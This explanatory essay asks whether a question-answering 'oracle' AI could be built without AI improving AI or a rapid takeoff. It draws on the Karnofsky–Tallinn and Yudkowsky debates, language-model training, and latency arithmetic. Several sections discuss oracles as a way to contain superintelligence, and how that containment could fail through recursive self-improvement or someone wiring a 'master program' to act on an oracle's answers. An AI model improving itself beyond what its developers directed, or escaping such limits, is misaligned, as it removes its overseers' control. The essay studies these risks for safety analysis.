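# Can an oracle AI be built without a rapid takeoff?

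## What is an oracle AI, and what would it mean to build one without bootstrapping?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions, leaving the person who asked to decide what happens next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate. The main early study, *Thinking inside the box* (2012) by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions".

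The three authors studied oracle AI for safety reasons. An AI far more intelligent than people would have great power over the future, its goals might be flawed, and nobody knew how to guarantee good ones. Limiting such an AI to answering questions looked like a way to get much of the benefit at less risk. The authors judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

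The restriction applies to the finished system, not to how it is developed. An oracle is only useful if its answers are better than what people can work out for themselves, and that takes a very capable system. Many writers have held that developers could build such a system only by using AI to improve AI, with each version building a better one, perhaps in a matter of days. If they are right, developers would have to go through a risky process to get a system that is meant to be safe.

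Bootstrapping is any use of an AI system's own output or labour to make a more capable system, however small the contribution. Leading AI companies in 2026 all do some bootstrapping, and people who argue about whether an oracle needs it often have different amounts in mind.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with several other kinds of system. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, notes for a reading group on the book, gives his definitions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. If a health ministry wanted to reduce malaria, an oracle would tell it which measures would work best. A genie told to halve the number of cases would order the bed nets, hire the sprayers and then stop. A sovereign with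 the standing objective of reducing disease might start on malaria without anyone asking, and then move on to cholera.

In Bostrom's scheme, a tool is a system not designed for goal-directed behaviour. The idea owes most to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who elaborated it in a 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn and returned to it in a 2012 post. *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's notes for the following week, reproduces the core of it. Karnofsky described two programs that first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

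An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Engineers now use the word in much the same way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a system as an agent if a language model runs in a loop, receiving observations and acting through software tools until it meets some stopping condition. The same model run once, without the loop, is not an agent. A trained model can therefore serve as an oracle or as an agent, depending on the software around it.

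The terms "oracle" and "tool" overlap, but "oracle" describes what a system outputs, while "tool" describes how it works inside. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only by giving answers. Whether a strong question-answerer could lack goals altogether is disputed. LessWrong's entry divides the goal-free candidates into three types: predictors, which take in data and give probabilities for future data; question-answerers, which respond to specific queries; and advisors, which work out what people ought to do. According to the entry, an advisor is no easier to build than an AI whose goals fully match human values.

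Narrow oracles have existed for decades. Bostrom's example is the calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for everything else. People designed it without help from AI, so in a trivial sense an oracle AI can be built without a rapid takeoff. The question is harder for an oracle that covers many domains. In a Gresham College lecture, Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out that Bostrom had to include "many very general cognitive domains" in his definition of superintelligence because machines have long beaten people at arithmetic and chess.

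Bostrom also thought that anyone able to make a good oracle could probably make a generally capable AI, and that each kind of system could more or less imitate the others. For example, the ministry could follow an oracle's instructions line by line and end up with roughly what a genie would have done. A developer could likewise ask an oracle how to build a better AI, which would make the oracle part of a bootstrapping process.

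### How a language model comes to answer a question

The strongest question-answering systems in 2026 are language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Numbers called weights determine the function's behaviour, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

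In pretraining, developers start with random weights and run a training program over an enormous body of text. At each position, the program looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, computes a penalty of −log *p*, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty is about ten times as large when the model gave the right token a probability of one thousandth as when it gave it a probability of one half. Nobody teaches the model facts directly, but it can hardly get good at predicting the last line of a proof without learning something about how proofs work.

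In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a procedure scores them, and the training program raises the probability of the token sequences that scored well. A procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program's test suite, is a verifier. Chen and colleagues use that word only for procedures with some guarantee, and use "judge" for a model that only gives an opinion on another model's work. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of an international scientific review, reports that developers increasingly get their improvements from this kind of refinement after pretraining.

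After training, developers usually leave the weights fixed. To answer a question, the software runs the function, adds the resulting token to the text, and runs the function again. The model may write out lengthy reasoning before it gives the answer. Training compute is the computation developers use to make the model, and inference compute is the computation used to produce one answer.

Training a model takes far more calculation than answering a question with it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law blog's summary of the same review, reports that the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per weight for each token. A model that uses 100 billion weights to write a 1,000-token answer therefore performs about 2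 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes as much calculation as 500 billion such answers. A model can give a good answer in seconds because nearly all the calculation behind it was done months earlier, during training.

### Three readings of "the best answers in a few seconds"

People who want an oracle tend to want the best answers within a few seconds. Machines already satisfy a weak version of that wish in many fields, but nothing will ever satisfy it literally.

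On the weak reading, the oracle has to beat any expert who gets the same few seconds, and speed alone is enough for that. A cardiologist can offer little more than a first impression in five seconds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, notes that language models can take in several books in about that time.

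A more demanding reading requires the oracle to answer in seconds a question that would take an expert months. Such an oracle would be very valuable. A hospital, for example, could get an answer within hours that a research team would have needed months to find. But the oracle would have to be both highly intelligent and nearly instant, and even a superintelligent system might not be that fast. Genewein and colleagues say an artificial superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should be at least ten times faster than they are. A system could meet that very high bar and still need most of a year for its hardest answers.

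Taken literally, "the best answers" means the best possible answers, which no system can supply, however it is built. Suppose an AI could always predict correctly whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Since the AI is itself a program, a programmer could put a copy of it inside a second program. The second program uses the copy to predict its own behavior, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The prediction is wrong either way. This is the halting problem, and more intelligence does not help, because the proof applies however the AI works. A time limit adds further failures, since some answers take more steps to compute than any machine can perform in a few seconds.

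Mathematicians can describe an ideal predictor. It gives every computable hypothesis about the world a starting probability that falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that expresses it, then updates those probabilities by Bayes's rule as observations come in. No other method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more, though another method may do better in a particular world. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Genewein and colleagues treat as the upper limit of machine intelligence, adds planning to this predictor. No computer can run either one, because both are incomputable. Real systems can approach the ideal from below, but the brute-force ways of doing so need rapidly growing amounts of compute for modest gains.

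Reasoning alone also can't recover a measurement that nobody took, and an experiment that no computer can simulate precisely enough has to run in real time. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that these limits seldom settle a practical question, because many are worst-case results and an approximate answer is often very good. But the limits do rule out the literal reading as an engineering target, so the version worth debating is the one defined by months of an expert's work.

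### A ladder of bootstrapping

Bootstrapping is a matter of degree, and it increases as AI does more of the work of making AI.

1. **People do everything.** They gather the text, write the training code and choose the experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by the company that makes the Claude models, describes its work from 2021 to 2023 in these terms: people wrote code and documents on laptops.
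2. **The model trains on its own checked answers.** In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers are known. A program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, the developers train the model on those, and the cycle repeats.
3. **AI writes code that people direct.** In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Engineers supplied the goals and reviewed the results.
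4. **AI does most of the research.** In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.
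5. **The system changes itself unaided.** The nearest examples are small. *ReSI* (2026) describes one, AIDE², in which an AI research agent rewrites itself and each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

The leading companies say their AI still falls short of full self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it had not arrived and was not inevitable, and that its models were still much weaker than people at choosing which goals to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports a target date of March 2028 and describes OpenAI's September 2026 system as a research "intern" that completes well-defined tasks while people decide what needs doing.

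Self-modification, the top step, means that a system changes its own code or weights without people deciding each change. These changes need not improve the system. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its lowest level includes computer viruses that keep altering their own code without performing any better. The middle level covers systems that improve within a fixed framework and run into diminishing returns. Only systems at the highest level get better at improving themselves, and the paper finds that no deployed system has convincingly reached it.

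Recursive self-improvement is the strong form of bootstrapping, in which AI does the research that makes its successors better at that same research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the process can run through a whole organisation of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. It does not require a program that edits itself. Its defining feature is that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next, so a company has not shown recursive self-improvement merely by having AI write most of its code.

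"Without bootstrapping" therefore means something different at each step. Forbidding all of it rules out even training on checked answers, which includes much of the reinforcement learning behind the strongest current models. A developer who allows such training but no AI-written code keeps a powerful way to improve a model's reasoning but loses a great deal of engineering speed. Letting AI write code while requiring people to choose and interpret the experiments is close to ordinary practice in 2025. Banning only unaided self-change would permit a research programme that AI runs almost entirely, as long as a person approves each new version. Writers who agree on every fact may therefore still disagree about whether a capable oracle is impossible without bootstrapping or companies have nearly built one without it.

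Chen and colleagues treat a different distinction as the important one. Improvement against a fixed outside standard tends to level off, but improvement in which the system also alters the standard or the machinery of improvement need not. Nearly all the papers in their survey involve a fixed standard. This distinction is separate from the ladder, since an agent may rewrite its own code every hour and still be judged by a test that people wrote and it cannot change.

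### Takeoff, and why its speed is a separate matter

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Other researchers use the terms differently. Some call a takeoff of a few years slow, because it leaves time to experiment with safety measures, and others call it fast, because governments could hardly respond in time. The length of a takeoff also depends on where one starts counting. If an economy doubled in sixteen years, then in eight, then four, then two, one could measure its takeoff in decades or in years. People who ask whether an oracle requires a *rapid* takeoff are worried about one that takes days to months, which includes Bostrom's fast takeoffs and the shortest of his moderate ones.

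It is tempting to think that a rapid takeoff just is what happens when AI improves AI. But either can occur without the other.

Suppose people find a design for human-level AI that runs on very cheap hardware. Its owners could buy a thousand times as many machines that same month, and capability would leap even though no AI had done any research. Bostrom called this unused hardware a hardware overhang. He also described a content overhang, in which a system learns to read well and then reads the world's libraries in days. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier discussion in the same reading group, made the good point that developers would probably have used the cheap hardware and the available text before AI reached human level. Another participant added that each such jump can happen only once. These points make a rapid takeoff by this route unlikely, though still possible.

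AI can also far surpass human level more gradually, without doing its own research. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual growth rates from the past decade. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, so three more years at that rate would increase effective computing power a thousandfold. People drove those trends for most of that decade. Recursive improvement is one of four routes to superintelligence they consider. The others are greater scale, new kinds of algorithm, and large collectives of AI systems working together. The routes can reinforce one another, but none of these other three depends on AI taking over AI research.

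Self-improvement also doesn't have to be quick. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it as a loop with a gain, which is how much a better AI speeds up later research, and a delay, which is how long that benefit takes to feed back into research. An AI may design an experiment in minutes, but training a successor can take weeks or months, and new chips take longer. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years. The gain can also shrink from one round to the next until the process fades out.

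In the same model, keeping people in the loop does not by itself keep it slow enough to rule out a rapid takeoff. Some of the potential gain from the AI's contributions is lost during evaluation, training and deployment, and how much depends on the whole development process. If researchers check and adopt the contributions efficiently, they can keep most of the gain even with many people still involved.

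## Why did early writers expect a capable oracle to need self-improvement?

The idea that machines might improve themselves is older than the debate about oracles. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, then find further improvements, and soon far surpass human intelligence. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The paper came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small research charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

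Writers in this circle usually pictured the machine reading and rewriting its own program. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in a piece for Self-Aware Systems (2007), described a self-improving system as one that has a model of its own program, its programming language, its hardware and the logic it reasons with. Such a system writes new code for itself, monitors the code as it runs and can change any part of itself. Anyone who thought of AI this way could easily explain how a superhuman oracle would be built, since people would only have to write a modest program that could write the rest of its own code.

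### Yudkowsky in 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, applied this picture to oracles in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He was responding to people who suggested building a superintelligence that only answers questions and so needs no goals. He replied that it would need goals to decide how to think. Before it could answer well, he argued, it would have to plan how to acquire knowledge, distil what it observed, pick good answers out of all possible responses, and keep rewriting its own program until it became highly intelligent.

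In the last item, an oracle becomes capable by improving itself. Yudkowsky treated this as common ground in that post and did not argue for it. Later in the post, he imagined an oracle making a billion successive changes to itself. He also wrote that he was not saying an oracle was impossible to build, but he thought people underestimated how hard it would be to build one that only answered questions.

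He gave his reasons that December in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises one of them: a process that is good at developing other processes should either fizzle out or explode once it is turned on itself. For example, suppose each improvement makes *k* further improvements possible on average. If *k* is 0.5, a first improvement leads to one more in total, and if *k* is 0.9 it leads to nine. If *k* is 1.1, the process never stops, and the fiftieth round is more than a hundred times the size of the first. Steady progress would require *k* to stay very close to 1, which Yudkowsky thought extremely unlikely.

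In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky added that he expected a sudden change once an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do. He compared this to being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook in addition to the AI's own code. He guessed that this ability would appear at about the time an AI approached human level in general, but admitted that he was relying only on an untrustworthy intuition.

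A day later, Yudkowsky described a case that comes close to an oracle built by people. Programmers who partly understand intelligence build a mind that performs many tasks well but can't handle modifying itself, and they push it fairly smoothly to the level of an average person. He thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him, but he saw nothing that ruled it out. He said the same mind should not then keep improving smoothly to somewhat past the level of very smart humans without an intelligence explosion.

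That was a testable prediction, but he didn't defend its assumption that a system able to do AI theory would actually do it. If its owners only ask it about malaria, its skill at AI research doesn't improve the system. The prediction therefore requires someone, or the system itself, to use that skill for self-improvement.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Holden Karnofsky questioned this whole view in 2011, when he was assessing SIAI for GiveWell and wanted to know whether its research would ever be needed. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records the dispute through a paraphrase of a call and six weeks of emails. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major SIAI donor. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of Anthropic, also took part in the call.

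Karnofsky pointed out that SIAI was assuming that there would be a "hard takeoff", the overnight arrival of an extremely powerful machine, and that it would happen through a computer rewriting its own source code. He accepted the first assumption for the sake of argument and disputed the second.

Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Once people worked out how to make a computer do sums, computers surpassed people at sums practically overnight, without having to rewrite themselves. Engineers took procedures that people already understood and had machines run them faster and more reliably. Karnofsky argued that if researchers came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, they could program that too, and the result would immediately predict far better than people.

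Karnofsky's oracle therefore avoids recursive self-improvement but not a rapid takeoff, since he expected it to appear overnight. He offered it as proof that a fast takeoff can be safe. The analogy does little to show that an oracle could arrive gradually.

It also doesn't explain how anyone would reach the necessary understanding. People knew how to add long before they built computers, but in 2011 nobody could write down a general procedure for prediction. Karnofsky guessed that researchers would find one by working out what the human brain does and running a purer version on better hardware.

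### The sketch of a program

Karnofsky first described his oracle as two lines of code, one that calculated a prediction from some data and a hypothetical action, and another that printed it. On 18 May he sent Tallinn a longer version, which he and Tallinn nicknamed the "Google Maps AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) With a health ministry as the user, it works like this:

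1. `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the ministry's request into a scoring rule. If the ministry wants less malaria, outcomes with fewer cases get higher scores.
2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop through a fixed list of things the ministry could do, such as handing out bed nets or draining a marsh.
3. `prediction_function($action,$data)` takes one of those actions, together with a fixed body of data larger than any person could absorb, and calculates what would happen.
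4. `utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted result.
5. An `if` statement compares the score with the best so far and keeps whichever action is ahead.
6. `report($leading_action)`, after the loop ends, shows the winner in something like the Google Maps display, with its predicted consequences broken down so that the ministry can examine them.

Karnofsky said that only `prediction_function` had to do anything that existing people and computers couldn't. No line of the program changes its own code, gathers new data or acquires more hardware. He asked which function worried Tallinn.

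Tallinn named `prediction_function` and later called it a rug with all the potential problems swept under it, which was a fair criticism. The sketch gives good reason to think that a superhuman predictor would not have to rewrite itself *while answering*, since a calculation can be very powerful and still only return a number. But the sketch doesn't show how to obtain such a function, which is mostly what people who thought an oracle needed self-improvement were talking about.

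### Tallinn's three scenarios

Tallinn said that he had never considered this kind of oracle, and he asked two questions about it. The first was how powerful such a system could be, and in particular whether it could program computers better than people can. The second was whether the prediction algorithm would be easier to devise than a self-improvement cycle, which developers could start and then leave to run.

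The next day Tallinn proposed three scenarios. In the first, the oracle couldn't predict the effects of changes to its own code and hardware. He thought such an oracle was not really more powerful than its creators, so he would not call its arrival a takeoff. In the second, the oracle could predict those effects better than its developers and made the changes, which would result in the classic recursive takeoff. In the third, the oracle could improve itself but did not.

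Tallinn at first assumed that the third kind of oracle would need a protective mechanism to stop it from improving itself. Karnofsky asked why a program that only prints predictions would need one. Tallinn conceded the point and reworded the scenario to cover any reason the oracle might not improve itself, including a lack of drive. He still considered the scenario unstable, because someone could attach a trivial "master program" that acted on the oracle's answers.

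The first scenario is the doubtful one. A weather model predicts storms better than the people who wrote it, but it cannot predict what would happen if they changed its code. One reader in the LessWrong thread *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) noted that machines already made better predictions than people in chess and weather, and that much of this progress had not come from copying the brain. Tallinn could answer that these were narrow systems. So the dispute was about whether one system could beat experts across many fields and still be poor at AI research.

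Karnofsky found it easy to imagine an oracle that could cure every disease but couldn't make changes to its own algorithm that it *knew* would improve its predictions in every domain. Tallinn replied that such a system would be a narrow AI, because it couldn't program and would be bad at predicting people whenever their actions depended on skills it lacked. Karnofsky did not accept this, because he didn't think programming was the main obstacle.

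Tallinn judged the recursive scenario more likely than the third because he thought it was easier. A developer could use early versions of a superintelligent program to help build later ones, much as programmers use a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) to compile its next version. Machines are good at different things from people, so even an unfinished AI would be useful to its developers. He later added that software teams are always looking for programming talent and would hardly ignore a promising source of it that they already had.

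### Could anything improve on evolution's design?

The first of Karnofsky's two main replies was that the human prediction algorithm came out of millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which an oracle on a computer could not repeat. Even something much smarter than people might therefore find no quick way to improve on it. As another example of the limits of intelligence, he noted that people are far smarter than insects but still can't predict precisely what one will do.

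Tallinn gave four reasons to doubt that evolution had left so little room for improvement. Human cognition is recent, so evolution has had little time to refine it. Evolution had to build brains out of unsuitable materials while keeping the rest of the body working. It selected for the survival of genes, not for clear thinking, as people's many cognitive biases suggest. A non-human mind would have different strengths, such as following extremely long chains of inference, and would probably find easy improvements that people had missed.

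Karnofsky thought the last two points mattered less than they seemed, because researchers who implemented a pure form of the human algorithm would already have removed the distractions and biases. He accepted the others but couldn't say whether they outweighed evolution's head start. He assigned substantial probability both to an AGI being able to improve its own algorithm and to it being unable to, at least efficiently. Tallinn's argument was stronger. Evolution's extensive search is a reason to think its design is hard to match from scratch, but a much weaker reason to think nobody could improve that design once they had a working copy on a computer to experiment with.

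The second reply was that by the time an AI could improve itself, people would already have a useful oracle, so they wouldn't need self-improvement to build one. To improve a general intelligence, a program must be able to tell whether a change makes that intelligence better, and Karnofsky thought this would require a formal understanding of what general intelligence consists of. Anyone who had that understanding could build the oracle directly. He also argued that a program that could write a general intelligence better than people can is probably a general intelligence already.

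This is a strong reply to the scenario where a program much less capable than people rewrites itself into something brilliant. It is weaker against gradual improvement, because a program can speed up part of the work without being able to do all of it. Evolution is also an awkward example for Karnofsky, because it produced intelligence without having any.

The two men were partly arguing about different amounts of bootstrapping. When Tallinn brought up compilers, Karnofsky agreed that developers would build and use tools along the way. He also expected them to ask an early AGI how to improve it and then consider its suggestions. But he couldn't see how a computer dumber than people could modify its own code, unaided, until it was smarter than they were. Tallinn's compiler example didn't require that. Both could have accepted a process in which AI does much of the work and people decide what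 to adopt, which is roughly how leading AI companies were working fifteen years later.

### Tallinn's odds

By late June the two had agreed to assume that the oracle could outperform the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. This ruled out Tallinn's first scenario by definition. The remaining dispute was mostly about what people would do with such a system, and Tallinn agreed that it was possible, in the sense that an asteroid strike is possible.

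Tallinn then restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99% confidence that, barring some unrelated disaster, the first AGI would be an oracle of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another class of AGI. He put the probability of all three below 10% from the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% once he weighed other evidence.

These figures cover not only whether people could build an oracle without self-improvement, but also whether it would come first, whether it would be safe and whether people would leave it alone. Three conditions that each had about a 46% chance, given the ones before, would have a combined probability of 10%. If each had about a 22% chance, the combined probability would be 1%. Someone could therefore share Tallinn's pessimism about the combination and still think it quite likely that people could build the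 oracle.

Karnofsky said the restatement was close enough for now, though not exactly his position. He thought oracles accounted for most of the ways AGI might appear. But he considered it more likely that narrower AI would make SIAI's work irrelevant first, or that the whole framework was wrong. He also objected to counting conditions, since almost any prediction can be reworded as a long list of them. He thought SIAI's own forecast required many questionable things to be true at once.

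### Yudkowsky and the Rubik's Cube

Karnofsky published his criticisms of SIAI in May 2012, and Yudkowsky answered the part about oracles in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He first addressed the loop in Karnofsky's code. He pointed out that Google Maps doesn't examine every possible route, because there are far too many. It needs a method for finding good routes without looking at the rest, and for hard problems, devising that method is most of the difficulty.

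His example was the Rubik's Cube. Predicting the result of a sequence of turns is trivial, so for this puzzle Karnofsky's `prediction_function` already exists and is perfect. But a player has 18 possible moves at each step, counting a half-turn as one move, so there are 18²⁰, or roughly 10²⁵, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 400 million years to test them all for a single scrambled cube.

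Yudkowsky says it took fifteen years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce an algorithm that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. The researchers who completed this work in 2010 had to find structure in the puzzle to make the search manageable. They divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets and found a way to search each set as a whole. Using the cube's symmetries and the overlaps between sets, they cut the number of sets to solve to about 56 million. Their program solved each set in about twenty seconds, so the calculation took around 35 years of processor time, spread over many computers.

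To do this, people had to understand the structure of the problem and then invent a program that searches in a way no human does. The brain's ordinary planning ability would not have been enough, even with a great deal of patience. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle able to beat humanity's best solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code. A faster copy of the human prediction algorithm could beat those solutions only if it could also invent better algorithms.

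"Its own code" could mean the code that the oracle writes or the code that it is made of. The cube researchers wrote a new program without modifying themselves, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. So the example gives a good reason to expect that a strong oracle must be able to write programs, but no reason to expect that it must rewrite itself.

Readers of both exchanges recognised that the argument depended on this step. A commenter in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* gave about a 1% chance that Karnofsky's oracle could have a ready-made algorithm for every possible question, and thought the oracle was much more likely to write new code for new problems. Years later, Eli called the claim about writing code the crux of Yudkowsky's argument and asked whether it was true. Eli suspected that people have basically one learning algorithm in the cortex and use it to acquire many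 specialised methods, so a single general algorithm might handle many kinds of problems.

If Yudkowsky was right about the cube, though, Tallinn's first scenario becomes hard to sustain. An oracle that can do original computer science can probably do some AI research, because AI research is largely computer science. It could then help improve itself, even if building it had not required self-improvement.

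Yudkowsky considered whether people could use their own understanding of cognitive algorithms to build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself, and wrote that "this seems unlikely, but not impossible". If they could, he added, it would remove only one part of the safety problem. Researchers would still have to work out how the oracle understands what the user wants, models the world, finds good plans without checking every possible one, and explains its answers. He called these four components "magical", meaning nobody had yet said how they worked.

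In the comments, Karnofsky replied that ordinary software developers had coped with similar difficulties, and that Google Maps gives people a usable explanation of calculations they could never follow directly. Yudkowsky answered that nobody gets AI by extending ordinary software until it becomes intelligent. He added that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and that its recommendations would be much harder to explain than a route.

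### What changes when nobody writes the intelligence by hand

All three men mostly expected that people or a machine would write intelligence down as an algorithm. Karnofsky thought people might do it by understanding the brain. Yudkowsky doubted that people could do the whole job, so the machine would have to finish it. If those are the only two options, anyone pessimistic about human understanding will conclude that a capable oracle needs self-improvement.

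Decades earlier, Alan Turing had considered a third option, programming a child's mind and then educating it. Hall (2007) recalls that Turing compared this with programming an adult mind directly, a job for sixty programmers as brilliant as himself. Hall estimated that the education would take less than 1% of the effort of direct programming.

Language models are closer to Turing's child than to anything in the 2011 emails, because they get their knowledge from text and not from programmers. Karnofsky had rejected learning by trial and error as a route to general intelligence because he thought it would need a perfect simulation of the real world and a way to recognise improvements. Pretraining needs neither a simulation nor a theory of intelligence. Existing text is a large if incomplete record of the world, and the penalty for a badly predicted token shows whether a change to the weights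 has helped. When Tallinn first restated Karnofsky's scenario, he took it to exclude both self-improvement and unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled data. The language models built since then relied heavily on unsupervised learning, and self-improvement contributed almost nothing to the early ones.

Yudkowsky's item about source code was therefore wrong as a general requirement for capable question-answering. The early language models are the clearest evidence, because by 2026 AI was writing much of the code behind later ones. The early models make it hard to argue that an oracle must begin by rewriting itself, though they don't prove that people could have built systems far beyond human level without AI's help.

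Training also changes what self-improvement would involve. Omohundro's system can read its own program and reason about each change, but a language model's abilities are in its weights, which neither the model nor its makers can read like a program. Yudkowsky has come to stress this. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he and his co-author Nate Soares describe general-purpose AI systems as "grown, not crafted". An AI trying to build a better successor would have to work much as human researchers do, by changing the data or the training method, running an experiment and measuring the result. That makes a billion quick rewrites in a row implausible for such systems, although an AI might still run experiments much faster than people can.

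Karnofsky was also wrong to expect that researchers would understand the prediction algorithm before they built it. They built very good predictors without that understanding. Yudkowsky's warnings about opaque systems have held up better than Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps.

In 2017 Yudkowsky partly stopped linking a fast takeoff to self-improvement, after Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level in three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he recalled that most of his argument with Hanson had been about self-improvement, and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", his word for a very fast takeoff. The result supports Karnofsky's claim that a machine can pass people quickly without redesigning itself, but it weakens the hope that ruling out self-improvement would guarantee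 a slow takeoff. Go also has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, which was the condition Karnofsky had attached to learning by trial and error.

The prediction from December 2008 is harder to judge. People have advanced AI a long way without the system modifying itself, which Yudkowsky said would count somewhat against him. But by April 2026 AI agents had begun designing AI experiments, the kind of work he expected to set off the explosion. His stronger claim, that no such system would keep improving smoothly well past the best humans, is unresolved.

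On 12 May 2011, Tallinn asked whether a powerful predictor would be easier to devise than a self-improvement cycle, and whether such a predictor could become a better programmer than its makers. The answers have pointed in opposite directions. People did devise the predictor first. Karnofsky had thought such a predictor might be able to cure every disease and still have no useful way to improve itself, but programming was one of the first things language models did well, and by May 2026 one of them was writing most of the code at the company that made it.

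## How good can an answer be if it must come within seconds?

Karnofsky's sketch of an oracle had no time limit. The program could have run for a year before printing its recommendation, and his argument with Tallinn would have been the same. Requiring an answer within seconds adds a constraint, which is severe for a language model because it writes its reasoning one token at a time and each token takes a certain minimum time.

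### How much a model can write in three seconds

To produce one token, the computer has to read from memory every weight that the model uses for that token. Many large models use only some of their weights at a time, and engineers call these the active parameters. Suppose a model has 200 billion active parameters at one byte each and runs on eight chips. Each chip can read 8 terabytes a second, about the speed of the best AI chips in 2025. The chips divide the weights between them, so the shortest possible time per token is

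200 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (8 × 8 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 0.0031 seconds.

At that speed, three seconds is enough for 960 tokens, or roughly 700 English words, which must cover both the reasoning and the answer. Real systems are slower because the chips also have to exchange intermediate results and re-read stored data about the text so far.

The calculation takes hardly any of this time. At two operations per weight, a token needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations. If each of the eight chips performs 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they finish in about 11 microseconds and then sit idle until more weights arrive. Once a chip has loaded a weight, it can apply it to hundreds of tokens at once, so a model can read text much faster than it can write it. At full speed, these chips could process a 100,000-token novel in a little over a second, because all the tokens are available from the start. In the same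 time the model could write only about 350 tokens, because it has to choose each one before starting the next.

Engineers can raise the limit. Storing each weight in half a byte roughly doubles the speed. A small model can guess the next few tokens, and the large model can check all the guesses in a single pass. Companies also design chips to make models write faster, such as the one described in OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). If all this made writing ten times faster, three seconds would allow about 10,000 tokens, still far fewer than the millions that AI systems used on hard mathematical problems in 2026.

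A smaller model also writes faster, because the chips have fewer parameters to read from memory for each token. A developer with a strict time limit therefore has to choose between a large model with more knowledge and a small one that can do more reasoning within the limit.

### Why extra copies can't replace extra time

The idle chips can run many copies of a model on the same question. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of finding the right answer, and a verifier can recognise it. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, so at least one of 300 attempts succeeds about 95% of the time. Without a verifier the gain can disappear, because the system will have about three right answers among 300 and no reliable way to pick them out.

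Running more copies allows more attempts in parallel, but each copy still has only 960 tokens. If the shortest route to an answer takes 5,000 tokens and every step depends on the one before, each copy's chance of success is close to zero, and running 300 copies barely helps.

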